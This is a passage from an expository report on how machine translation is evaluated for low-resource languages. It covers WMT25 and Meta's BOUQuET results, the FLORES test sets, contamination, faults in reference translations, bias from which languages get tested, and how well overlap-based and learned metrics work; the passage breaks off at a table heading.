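WMT25 is still the best source of human scores for individual systems in both a high-resource and a low-resource language. In the ratings from Kocmi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7 out of 100 for English into Czech and 94.9 for English into Bhojpuri. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a competition entry, scored 87.1 into Czech but 1.7 into Bhojpuri.

The two systems were nearly interchangeable for Czech readers, but in Bhojpuri one was excellent and the other useless. A score of 1.7 means that the raters scored almost every passage close to the minimum. Clumsy but understandable Bhojpuri would surely have scored higher, so the output was probably in another language, such as Hindi, or otherwise unreadable.

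Raters scored 11 systems in both languages, and rho across them is about 0.43. Unrelated rankings would reach or exceed that value roughly one time in ten. Without Shy-hunyuan-MT, rho rises to about 0.79. The Czech ranking was therefore a fairly good guide for ten of the systems and badly wrong about the eleventh, but a user can't tell from Czech scores which system will be the exception.

Automatic scores would not have helped here. The WMT25 organisers published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) before the human ratings were ready, and warned that it might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality score to choose among them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. In the human ratings, it placed considerably below the best systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 pairs.

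The organisers also chose the 11 systems for human rating mostly by automatic score, so weak systems are underrepresented, which tends to lower rho. As in WMT26, absolute scores are not comparable between languages, so Gemini's scores of 94.9 for Bhojpuri and 88.7 for Czech don't show that it translates better into Bhojpuri. The scores of 94.9 and 1.7 within Bhojpuri are comparable, because the same pool of raters judged both systems.

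In WMT25, human raters gave every system low scores on Maasai, another low-resource target language. The problem was low absolute quality, which choosing a different system could not have avoided.

### Meta's test of 16 systems

Two or three low-resource languages are a thin basis for a general rule. Alastruey and colleagues tested 16 systems on BOUQuET, their human-translated test set in 275 languages, and averaged the chrF++ scores over the languages at each resource level. The scores for translation from English, with each system's rank in brackets, are:

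| System | High-resource | Low-resource | Extremely low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63.6 (1) | 26.0 (4) | 16.0 (6) |
| NLLB-200 | 62.9 (2) | 24.6 (6) | 17.5 (2=) |
| Gemma 3 | 62.6 (3) | 24.0 (7) | 14.8 (10) |
| MADLAD | 62.2 (4) | 21.5 (10) | 15.3 (8) |
| OMT-NLLB | 61.1 (5) | 27.3 (3) | 17.5 (2=) |
| OMT-LLaMA 8B | 60.7 (6) | 30.8 (1) | 18.8 (1) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 60.2 (7) | 23.7 (8) | 16.2 (5) |
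| TranslateGemma | 59.5 (8) | 22.1 (9) | 15.5 (7) |
| OMT-LLaMA 3B | 59.4 (9) | 28.7 (2) | 16.8 (4) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 59.2 (10) | 20.2 (11) | 13.1 (11) |
| Tower+ | 58.9 (11) | 15.2 (13) | 11.3 (14) |
| Tiny Aya Global | 58.5 (12) | 13.3 (15) | 9.0 (16) |
| OMT-LLaMA 1B | 56.5 (13) | 25.1 (5) | 14.9 (9) |
| Aya-101 | 52.8 (14) | 16.6 (12) | 11.4 (13) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 52.7 (15) | 13.1 (16) | 9.5 (15) |
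| Hunyuan-MT | 47.8 (16) | 13.9 (14) | 12.4 (12) |

The four systems whose names begin with OMT are the project's own and were trained specifically for rare languages. Meta also made NLLB-200 and the two LLaMA 3 models, so it developed seven of the 16 systems as well as the test set. This is a reason for caution about the size of the OMT systems' lead. It matters less for the relation between the columns, which can also be calculated without the OMT systems.

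Across all 16 systems, rho between the high-resource and low-resource columns is 0.64. In 90 of the 120 possible pairs, the system with the better high-resource score also has the better low-resource score. Without the four OMT systems, rho rises to 0.93. The other 12 systems, whose developers did not set out to serve rare languages, rank almost identically in both groups, so their high-resource scores would have predicted their low-resource ranks very well. The OMT systems differ because their training favoured the languages that other developers neglected. The smallest of them, with 1 billion parameters, ranks 13th on high-resource languages and 5th on low-resource ones.

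Among the ten best systems on high-resource languages, which are the ones a buyer would consider, rho is only 0.21. Two unrelated rankings of ten systems would give at least that value more than a quarter of the time. The system that scores higher on high-resource languages also scores higher on low-resource languages in 27 of the 45 pairs (60%), compared with 50% expected by chance. Leaving out the three OMT systems, which were built for rare languages, raises rho for the remaining seven to 0.89, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the difference between those three and the rest.

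Choosing the model with the best score on high-resource languages would not have been a serious mistake here. That model, GPT-OSS 120B, ranks fourth on low-resource languages, 4.8 points behind the best. High-resource scores are more misleading for models ranked slightly lower. TranslateGemma, OMT-LLaMA 3B, GPT-OSS 20B, Tower+ and Tiny Aya all score between 58.5 and 59.5 on high-resource languages, so a buyer would consider them equal and perhaps choose the cheapest. On low-resource languages they score 22.1, 28.7, 20.2, 15.2 and 13.3 respectively, so the best has more than twice the score of the worst.

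The looser form of the level prediction, in which a user subtracts a fixed amount from the high-resource score, also fails for these five systems. The average drop from the high-resource to the low-resource column is 37 points over the 16 systems, but it ranges from 29.9 for OMT-LLaMA 8B to 45.2 for Tiny Aya. Subtracting 37 from the high-resource score gives an estimate of 21.5 for Tiny Aya, whose true low-resource score is 13.3, and 23.7 for OMT-LLaMA 8B, whose true score is 30.8. The two estimates differ by 2.2 points, but the true scores differ by 17.5.

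The average drop of 37 points is harder to interpret because chrF++ scores, like BLEU scores, depend partly on how a language builds its words. Part of the drop may therefore reflect differences between the languages rather than in translation quality. The comparison between systems avoids this problem because all 16 translated into the same languages.

### The bottom of the scale

The extremely low-resource column agrees with the high-resource column about as well as the low-resource column does, with a rho of 0.69 over the 16 systems, but its scores are very low, from 9.0 to 18.8. In a separate group of languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents, scores run from 8.2 to 14.3, and the best system is LLaMA 3 70B, a general model not trained for these languages. A translation can get a few points of chrF++ from names, numbers and borrowed words alone, so the ranking at this level probably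 has little to do with which systems can write the language.

Some of these low scores also result from how the test was run. NLLB-200, MADLAD and OMT-NLLB accept only target languages on a fixed list. When a target was missing, Alastruey and colleagues requested the most closely related supported language or, if there was none, a language from the same region, so the output was in the wrong language. The resulting scores fairly reflect what a user of such a model would get, but they measure language coverage more than translation skill. The team also ran the GPT-OSS models with little reasoning, because they otherwise sometimes got stuck in endless loops, and used Hunyuan-MT without the step that combines several of its translations. These models might do better in other settings.

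High-resource scores are a weaker guide for translation into English. Rho between the high-resource and extremely low-resource columns is 0.46, compared with 0.69 for translation from English. Tower+, a specialised translation model, ranks first when translating into English from high-resource languages, with a score of 66.5, but only tenth from extremely low-resource ones. One reason is that 13 of the 16 systems score within 5 points of each other on high-resource languages in this direction. They can all write good English, and the small differences between their scores don't show how well they understand a rare source language.

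### The same check on FLORES+

Alastruey and colleagues repeated the comparison on FLORES+, an older test set for about 200 languages that grew out of the NLLB project. The systems are otherwise the same, but Aya Expanse and EuroLLM replace the two smaller OMT-LLaMA models.

On FLORES+, rho between the high-resource and low-resource columns, again from English, is about 0.80 across the 16 systems and about 0.75 among the ten best on high-resource languages. High-resource scores therefore predict low-resource scores better on FLORES+ than on BOUQuET. The choice of languages may explain part of the difference. NLLB already covered most of the low-resource languages in FLORES+, so other developers have had years to collect data for them and test on them. The OMT systems have less of an advantage on these languages, and NLLB-200 is among the top three, compared with sixth on the low-resource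 languages of BOUQuET.

The exception on FLORES+ is EuroLLM, a model built mainly for European languages. It scores 55.7 on high-resource languages, just above TranslateGemma's 55.4, but on low-resource languages it scores 18.8, the lowest of the 16 systems, while TranslateGemma scores 30.5. Leaving out EuroLLM alone raises rho from 0.80 to about 0.88. The exceptions on BOUQuET did unexpectedly well on rare languages, whereas EuroLLM does unexpectedly badly, but both results follow from which languages the developers set out to cover. NLLB-200 and MADLAD also have the same high-resource score, 57.2, but on mid-resource languages NLLB-200 scores 44.3 and MADLAD 34.1.

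### Gains in Meta's tables

Several systems in these tables are versions or relatives of each other, so the tables can also test whether a gain on high-resource languages comes with a gain on low-resource ones. The differences in chrF++ on BOUQuET, from English, are:

| Change | High-resource | Low-resource | Extremely low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B to LLaMA 3 70B | +7.5 | +10.6 | +6.7 |
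| LLaMA 3 8B to OMT-LLaMA 8B | +8.0 | +17.7 | +9.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B to GPT-OSS 120B | +4.4 | +5.8 | +2.9 |
| OMT-LLaMA 1B to OMT-LLaMA 8B | +4.2 | +5.7 | +3.9 |
| NLLB-200 to OMT-NLLB | −1.8 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 to TranslateGemma | −3.1 | −1.9 | +0.7 |

Making the model larger improved translation for both groups in all three comparisons. The gains were 1.3 to 1.4 times as large for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. That ratio is fairly steady, but the models in each pair come from the same developer and share most of their training recipe.

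Specialised training is less predictable. Meta turned LLaMA 3 8B into OMT-LLaMA 8B by training it further on text in many languages and then on translation. On high-resource languages, this training gained 8.0 points, nearly the same as the 7.5 gained by moving to the 70-billion-parameter model. On low-resource languages, it gained 17.7 points, while the larger model gained 10.6. A developer who looked only at the high-resource scores would have seen no reason to prefer either, apart from cost.

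Replacing NLLB-200 with OMT-NLLB, which is about the same size and covers more source languages, lowers the score by 1.8 points on high-resource languages and raises it by 2.7 on low-resource ones. Someone who tested only high-resource languages would therefore have had reason to keep NLLB-200. On FLORES+, however, OMT-NLLB is 0.4 points better on high-resource languages and 2.1 points better on extremely low-resource ones. The sign of a small change on high-resource languages can evidently depend on the test set, which is one more reason not to base a decision about other languages on that change.

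TranslateGemma scores lower than Gemma 3, the model it comes from, on high-resource and low-resource languages, but slightly higher on extremely low-resource ones. FLORES+ shows the same pattern, with changes of −3.2, −1.0 and +1.1 respectively, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the sample. However, the translations into German or French may not really have gotten worse. Because its reinforcement learning used automatic quality scores as the reward, TranslateGemma may choose wording that is just as good but further from the reference, and chrF++ would give that wording a lower score.

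## Which test sets exist and how missing ones bias the results

Until the 2020s, nobody could run a comparison like Meta's, in which 16 systems translated the same sentences into more than 200 languages. Teams that built massively multilingual models usually tested them on held-out parts of their own data. Google's 2019 study of 103 languages used web text that Google had collected, and the 2020 study with up to 1,107 source languages used the Bible. Readers couldn't tell whether a model that scored 27 BLEU in one paper was better than a model that scored 22 in another, because the test sentences and often the languages were different.

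Held-out data also resembles the training data, so scores on it overstate how well a model translates other kinds of text. Much of the parallel text for Nepali and English, for example, came from software handbooks for GNOME and Ubuntu. A model could train on some pages, score well on the rest and still be unable to translate a newspaper.

Other researchers trained on a small part of the data for a high-resource pair, such as English and French, and treated the result as evidence about low-resource languages. In doing so, they built a form of the transfer assumption into their experiments. Guzmán, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The FLORES Evaluation Datasets for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, object that real low-resource languages are often distant from English, and that the texts available in English and the low-resource language often don't correspond.

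### FLORES, from two languages to more than 200

Guzmán and colleagues made the first FLORES set for Nepali and for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles in English, Nepali and Sinhala and had two people translate each one independently. Software then rejected pairs of translations that were very different or suspiciously alike. Three raters scored each remaining translation from 0 to 100, and the team discarded those averaging below 70. The test portion has 2,924 sentence pairs for Nepali and 2,905 for Sinhala. Half of the sentences were originally English and half Nepali or Sinhala, so a test of Nepali-to-English translation includes real Nepali prose.

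The next version gave this up to cover more languages. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, chose 3,001 English sentences and had professionals translate them into 101 languages. A third came from Wikinews, a third from the children's non-fiction site Wikijunior, and a third from the travel guide Wikivoyage. Because every language has the same sentences, a tester can score any of 10,100 directions, such as Xhosa to Zulu. But unless the source is English, the system is translating a translation, which may be more literal than ordinary writing. Goyal and colleagues conjectured that this matters little in low-resource languages, where systems still made many severe mistakes.

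One agency translated the sentences into each language and another checked the work. Despite clear instructions, some translators pasted in the output of online translation services, which would have given those services near-perfect scores on the copied sentences. The team therefore compared every translation with the services' output and sent back any language in which more than 10% of sentences looked copied. The second agency then counted errors and calculated a quality score, which had to reach 90%. Translators had to redo work in 45 languages, and each language took 61 days on average. The team left out several languages that still fell short after repeated attempts.

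Meta's NLLB project extended the set to 204 languages in 2022 as FLORES-200. The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) now maintains it as FLORES+, and speakers and researchers can add languages or correct existing translations. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) added Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, by translating from Portuguese. OLDI collects contributions through a yearly WMT task. Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, report eight accepted submissions, seven of which extended or revised existing sets. WMT called for contributions again in 2026. Because FLORES+ keeps changing, two papers that used different versions may have scored translations against different references.

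WMT first used FLORES-101 to compare systems across all its directions in 2021. Wenzek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Large-Scale Multilingual Machine Translation*, kept 992 of the sentences secret. Teams uploaded their models to an online platform that ran them on the hidden sentences, and were limited to one submission a day to prevent tuning to the test. Ten teams took part, but the results for all 10,100 directions cover only Microsoft, eBay and the organisers' baseline. Microsoft won, averaging 16.6 on a variant of BLEU against the baseline's 6.1. A team working on six African languages found that FLORES-101 lacked two of them, Fon and Kinyarwanda, and had to make its own small test set.

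### The newer alternatives

OLDI's *Related projects* page lists WMT24++ as one of two potential alternatives to FLORES. Cohere used WMT24++ to test North Small Translate. The test set's English texts come from the 2024 WMT competition and cover news, literature, social media and transcripts of speech. Each passage comes with its surrounding document.

Meta designed *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) to correct several faults of FLORES. Linguists wrote 250 original sentences each in German, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, and translated them into English. Meta later added Egyptian Arabic. The sentences form paragraphs in eight kinds of text, including dialogue, instructions, fiction and comments on social media. Notes explain the context, because a translator who sees only the English "you" can't know whether to address one person or several, or how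 politely. Translators can also choose their source language, so a speaker of Guarani who knows Spanish doesn't need English.

The BOUQuET test set grew from 9 languages to 275 in about a year. Community volunteers supplied 18 of them, and Meta paid agencies for the others. Alastruey and colleagues report that agencies relying only on English charged more, delivered worse translations and left much of the work unfinished. BOUQuET's sentences are simpler than those in some older sets. In the comparison by Andrews and colleagues, three systems scored higher on it than on a set of chat, news and health texts. Simple sentences help volunteers translate accurately, but a good score on them is weak evidence that a system translates contracts or medical leaflets well.

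The Bible covers far more languages than any of these. Alastruey and colleagues reserved the Gospel of John for testing because they consider it the most different from the other Gospels. Bible tests have an unusual weakness because the English and Mískito texts, for example, both descend from the Greek, and neither is necessarily a translation of the other. A system can translate the English faithfully and still lose points where the Mískito translators interpreted the Greek differently.

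| Test set | Languages and varieties | Kind of text | Original language | Risk that models saw it in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 213 | news, children's non-fiction, travel | English | high, as the originals are on public websites and most translations have been online since 2021 or 2022 |
| WMT24++ | 55, plus six varieties of Romansh | news, literature, social media, speech | English | low for models trained before 2025, higher for newer ones |
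| BOUQuET | 275 | eight kinds, from dialogue to instructions | eight languages other than English | low at first, rising since its release in 2025 |
| Gospel of John | 1,561 | scripture | Greek, though tests usually start from English | close to certain |

### References in the wrong variety

A test set that includes a language may not have references in the form its speakers write. Romansh, a language of Switzerland with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers, has five regional written forms and an official standard called Rumantsch Grischun. Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2025) commissioned separate translations into all six for *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter, and Vallader*. When they scored these human translations against each other with chrF, the two closest, Sursilvan and the official standard, reached only about 60. Google's Gemini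 2.5 Flash scored 58.7 when its Sursilvan output was compared with the Sursilvan reference. A tester with only the standard reference would therefore give a professional Sursilvan translation about the same score as Gemini got against the Sursilvan reference.

When Vamvas and colleagues asked Gemini to translate into Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, it apparently wrote mostly in the official standard. Of the six references, the standard one gave the output a score of 56.7 and the Sutsilvan one gave it 43.7. A single reference would have hidden this failure. *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem in southern Africa. FLORES+ already had Tsonga and Chichewa, and the study added Xichangana and Nyanja, the closely related varieties used in Mozambique, to measure how an evaluation changes when the reference is in the intended variety.

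### Test sentences in the training data

Contamination means a model saw the test sentences during training, so its score partly reflects memory. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures this effect in controlled machine translation experiments by deliberately adding test material to a language model's training data. Scores rose substantially when the model had seen both the source and its translation. Larger models gained more, and contamination had no measurable effect unless the training data contained enough of the language concerned.

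If a model needs to know a language fairly well before it can memorise a test in it, contamination will inflate the German score and leave the Maasai score almost unchanged. The German score will then predict Maasai quality less well than a score on text the model hasn't seen, and comparisons between a large and a small model will favour the large one.

Contamination can also affect translation directions that the model never trained on. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) compares Bloomz, a language model whose training included FLORES, with Llama. Contaminated models did moderately well in unseen directions, mainly because they had memorised the sentences in the target language. This problem can affect every FLORES test of translation into English, because the references are the original sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, which are likely to be in most large web collections.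 A system may therefore score well on Wolof-to-English translation by recognising a few names and recalling the English sentence.

Alastruey and colleagues accept that models have probably been trained on the whole Bible. Even if a developer removes John from the training data, about 30% of its verses have close equivalents in other books. The test is therefore informative mainly when a system fails. A good score on John may reflect memorization, but a system that can't translate John into a language is unlikely to be able to translate a letter from a school.

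### How good the FLORES+ references are

*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) checked the quality of FLORES+ in Japanese and three languages with less data: Asante Twi from Ghana, Jinghpaw from northern Myanmar and South Azerbaijani from Iran. For each language, one native speaker fluent in English compared the first 50 development sentences with their English originals. The annotators marked errors using the categories from the FLORES-101 guidelines and rated them as minor, major or critical. A critical error would make a reader lose the essence of the message.

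| Language | Correct sentences, out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40 |

The quality score gives each sentence three points if it is correct, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one, then expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. All four languages score far below the 90% that FLORES-101 required, but Goyal and colleagues never published the formula behind that figure, so Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own. A second formula, which divides the weighted errors by the number of words, gives 94 for Asante Twi, 86 for South Azerbaijani, 83 for Japanese and 71 for Jinghpaw. The choice of formula does not easily explain Jinghpaw's low score, since the annotator found 22 mistranslations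 and 20 omissions in 50 sentences.

The annotators traced many problems to the English originals. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a tennis "net point" or a "pit stop" in motor racing, and none for "spring", because Kachin State doesn't have four seasons. In South Azerbaijani, most faults were in spelling, often a missing invisible character that separates letters. Correcting them changed about 64% of the text measured by word edits but only 16% measured by character edits, so a word-based metric would penalize a correctly spelled translation much more than a character-based one would.

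Taguchi and colleagues also tested what a change of training data does to scores on different test sets. They fine-tuned a version of NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters on 38,113 sentence pairs from Jinghpaw folktales and other narratives, then measured BLEU from English into Jinghpaw:

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Narratives | 4.2 | 12.2 |
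| Textbook dialogues | 17.0 | 24.4 |

A developer testing only on FLORES+ would have rejected the change, and one testing only on the dialogues would have adopted it. The narratives come from the same collection as the training data, so the gain on them is unsurprising. The dialogues are better evidence because they come from a separate textbook, but there are only 222 of them and nobody rated the translations by hand.

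A third experiment is less convincing. Taguchi and colleagues made fake translations by copying only the names from the English, and these averaged 0.29 BLEU. They regard this as a weakness of the benchmark, but the score is very close to zero if it is on the same 0-to-100 scale as their other results, as it appears to be.

The study has three stated limits: it covers only 50 sentences per language, it used one annotator for each language and so couldn't measure agreement between annotators, and it doesn't provide a finished alternative to FLORES+. The first 50 sentences also probably come from only about 15 articles, because FLORES takes three or four neighbouring sentences from each. The results are a good reason to inspect a language's references before trusting them, but they can't show how many of the other 200 or so languages have the same faults.

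### Why an average over tested languages is too high

Languages with sponsors and qualified translators for a test set also tend to have more online text and parallel data, so systems translate them better. The languages left out of FLORES-101 for missing the quality threshold are an extreme case, since languages that lack good translators probably also lack good training data.

The figures from Alastruey and colleagues show how uneven the coverage is. This table counts the varieties in three test sets by Meta's resource levels:

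| Test set | High | Mid | Low | Extremely low | Zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 24 | 82 | 73 | 31 | 3 | 213 |
| BOUQuET | 23 | 72 | 79 | 48 | 53 | 275 |
| Gospel of John | 25 | 71 | 172 | 1,289 | 4 | 1,561 |
| In at least one of the three | 26 | 89 | 222 | 1,318 | 59 | 1,714 |

Half of the FLORES+ varieties are high- or mid-resource, compared with about 7% of the varieties that appear in at least one of the three sets. The share among the world's roughly 7,000 languages is lower still, because most of them have no usable test text.

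A test set with few low-resource languages can inflate a model's average score. One of Meta's experimental models, with 1 billion parameters, translated from English on FLORES+ with average chrF++ scores of 41.2 for high-resource languages, 23.2 for mid, 16.7 for low and 15.5 for extremely low. Weighting these scores by the number of FLORES+ languages at each level, and leaving out the few zero-resource languages, gives an overall average of 21.8. Weighting them by the counts in the last row of the table gives 16.4. The first average is a third higher only because FLORES+ contains relatively few languages at the lowest resource levels.

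Reporting each resource level separately removes this part of the bias, but some bias remains within each level because the low-resource languages that have test sets are probably the better-supported ones. Developers also concentrate on languages they can measure, so a tested language is likely to improve faster than an untested one with the same amount of data. The calculation above assumes that the untested languages at each level score as well as the tested ones, so 16.4 is probably still too high.

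Faulty references, by contrast, lower scores. If the Jinghpaw reference leaves out half of a sentence, a system that translates the whole sentence loses points. A published score for a single low-resource language may therefore be too low while the average across languages is too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Measuring the bias with 198 languages

Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, measured the bias within resource levels directly. They used Meta's NLLB model to translate four tests of language understanding, each available in 7 to 15 languages, into 198 languages. In these tests, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), whether two sentences are paraphrases (PAWS-X), which of two causes or effects is more plausible (XCOPA) and which of two endings fits a story (XStoryCloze).

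They ran three older multilingual models, XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101, and sorted the languages by their share of each model's training data. A low-resource language here is one that contributed less than 0.1%. For each level, they compared average accuracy on the languages in the original test with average accuracy on all the languages at that level. Both averages used the machine-translated questions. The results for low-resource languages, in percent, with the original selection first, were:

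| Test | XLM-R | BLOOMz | Aya-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 74.4 / 71.9 | 70.9 / 68.3 | 73.5 / 75.5 |
| XCOPA | 66.4 / 61.7 | 63.0 / 54.3 | 82.8 / 79.8 |
| XStoryCloze | 74.1 / 69.9 | 79.4 / 64.5 | 85.5 / 86.4 |

PAWS-X is missing because its original selection had no low-resource languages. In seven of the nine comparisons, the original selection gave an estimate that was 2.5 to 14.9 points too high. Both exceptions are for Aya-101, which its developers trained on 101 languages and tuned to follow instructions in many of them, so its quality may depend less on which low-resource languages a test includes. For high-resource languages, the original selections gave estimates between 2.4 points too high and 3.9 too low, with no consistent direction. A small sample was therefore a fair guide to the other languages when they were high-resource, but usually not when they were low-resource.

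These tests measure understanding, and the models never had to write in the low-resource language. Since transfer from related languages helps reading much more than writing, the bias could well be larger for translation into low-resource languages, but Choenni and colleagues didn't test this.

The questions were also machine-translated. Where NLLB translated badly, a model may have failed because the question was garbled, which would exaggerate the drop from the original selection to the wider one. Choenni and colleagues compared accuracy on machine and human translations of the same questions and found an average difference of only 2.6%. They also found no meaningful correlation between a language's translation quality and the models' accuracy in it. But they could compare machine and human translations only in languages that already had human ones, which are the better-supported languages.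 We can therefore be more confident about the direction of the bias than about its size.

### A checklist for choosing a test set

Someone choosing a test set for a particular language and use can work through these points in order:

1. **Variety and script.** Check the exact written form of the references with someone who reads the language. If the set has only a sibling variety, use it to rank systems with great caution and don't use it to judge the level.
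2. **Direction.** For translation out of the low-resource language, prefer sentences that its speakers wrote themselves. The Nepali and Sinhala sets of 2019 have them. In FLORES+, the source side is a translation from another language, usually English.
3. **Subject and style.** Compare the test sentences with the texts that the system will have to translate. A clinic would learn little from FLORES-101, in which only 67 of the 3,001 sentences are about health. The instructions in BOUQuET are closer in form, though still not medical.
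4. **Date.** Find out when the test set appeared and when the system's developers stopped collecting training data. If the test is older, test some newer sentences too and see whether the ranking of the systems changes.
5. **References.** Ask a fluent speaker to read 50 of them beside their sources. If many are wrong, correct them before scoring, or choose another set.
6. **Scores for the language itself.** Ask developers for the score in the language concerned. If they have only an average, ask which languages it covers and how many are at each resource level.
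7. **Version.** Record the version of the test set and score all the systems on the same one.
8. **No suitable set.** If only the Bible is available, use it to eliminate systems that can't write the language at all. For the ones that remain, a small test made from the user's own texts is better evidence than an average over other low-resource languages.

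## Choosing a metric and checking that it works in the language

A metric turns each system's output into a score. A metric's scores may match human judgments in Czech but not in Maasai, and a tester can't detect this from the scores alone. Anyone comparing systems in a low-resource language therefore needs evidence that the metric works in that language.

### Counting overlap: BLEU and chrF

BLEU compares word sequences. For each length from one to four words, it computes a precision, *p*, which is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is

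BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score of an output shorter than its reference. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the easy words. If any of the four precisions is zero, their product is zero, so testers usually compute BLEU over a full test set rather than for each sentence.

chrF compares sequences of characters, normally from one to six characters long and ignoring spaces. It uses both precision and recall, the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. With chrP and chrR as the averages of the two over the six lengths,

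chrF = (1 + β²) × chrP × chrR / (β² × chrP + chrR)

Testers usually set β to 2, which makes recall count twice as much as precision, so omissions lower the score more. chrF++ adds sequences of one and two words to the averages.

Turkish shows why characters matter. The word *evlerimizde* means "in our houses" and consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-de* (in). Suppose that this is the reference and a system writes *evimizde*, "in our house". The counts are:

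| Sequence length | In the output | In the reference | Shared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Average | | | | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The formula gives 5 × 0.66 × 0.43 / (4 × 0.66 + 0.43), or 46.5 on the usual 0 to 100 scale if the averages are not rounded first. A word-based metric finds no match and scores *evimizde* the same as a random word. In a language that packs a phrase into one word, most words have many possible forms, and a system that gets the stem and two of three endings right should get some credit. Character overlap also tolerates small spelling differences, which are common in languages without a settled standard.

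The same tolerance is a weakness when one letter changes the meaning. *Evlerimizden*, "from our houses", scores 97.6 against the same reference, far higher than *evimizde*. But a reader looking for a clinic might well prefer *evimizde*, which only gets the number wrong, to *evlerimizden*, which gets the direction wrong.

### Why overlap scores don't compare across languages

The same mistake in English would be "in our house" for "in our houses". Two of the three words match, and chrF is 89.9, compared with 46.5 in Turkish. Both mistakes lose the same meaning, and the difference in score comes entirely from how the two languages build words. A system with a chrF of 60 in English and 45 in Turkish may therefore translate equally well into both.

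Differences in writing systems and translators' habits have similar effects. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, used four language models to translate the same 22 medical documents into eight languages. BLEU scores against professional translations ranged from 15.5 to 54.3 across the languages. Chinese scored lowest, although it has far more data than Tagalog or Haitian Creole. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that Chinese was the hardest language for these models.

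Learned metrics have a similar problem. They give translations of equal quality different scores in different languages. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) call this cross-lingual scoring bias in *XQ-MEval*, and they therefore question the common practice of averaging scores over languages. An average can still rank systems if all of them translated the same sentences into the same languages, but a language with a wide range of scores will influence the ranking more than one with a narrow range.

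### Learned metrics and the ratings behind them

A learned metric predicts the score a human rater would give. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes several. COMET-22 uses a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to turn the source, the output and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content, then combines these into a score. Its developers trained it on human ratings from the WMT competitions of 2017 to 2019 and one other collection. MetricX-25 is based on Gemma 3 and was trained on ratings from 2015 to 2023. BERTScore and YiSi-1 are intermediate between learned metrics and chrF, because they use a pre-trained model to match each word of the output with words of similar meaning in the reference but are not trained on human ratings.

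These metrics can give a high score to a good paraphrase, which chrF would penalise. But they depend on how well the underlying model represents the language, and the trained ones also depend on human ratings. If the model was trained on almost no Maasai text, its representation of a Maasai sentence may contain little more than the names and loanwords. If nobody rated Maasai translations, the metric's training data has no examples of major errors in Maasai. Lavie and colleagues note that a trained metric's scores for each language tend to follow the quality of that language's translations in the training data. Trained metrics are therefore likely to give low and more erratic scores to translations into a low-resource language.

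A metric doesn't always need training on human ratings in the language, however. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compares four metrics with human judgements of translations between Spanish and Esperanto. MetricX and COMET agreed best with the human judgements in both directions, although neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto. chrF++ agreed less well, and BLEU's agreement was close to random from Spanish into Esperanto. MetricX and COMET probably did well because Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages that are well represented in their training data. There is less reason to expect them to work for a language whose relatives are also missing from that data.

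Like learned metrics, chrF++ can be unreliable. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) reports that chrF++ agreed with human judgements of translations into Bhili, a language of western India, better than BLEU on word fragments did. But its rho was only 0.25 for translations from Hindi and 0.20 for those from English. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement, was 0.18 and 0.14. If we ignore ties, chrF++ put two translations in the same order as a person about 59% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

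### How the metrics did at WMT25

The WMT25 competition compared 48 automatic metrics with human ratings of the translation systems. Lavie and colleagues averaged the results over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level score measures how closely a metric matches the human ratings on which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is. The passage-level score measures how often the metric and the human raters put two translations of the same passage in the same order or both rate them as tied. A perfect score is 1 at either level.

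| Automatic rater | How it works | Systems | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
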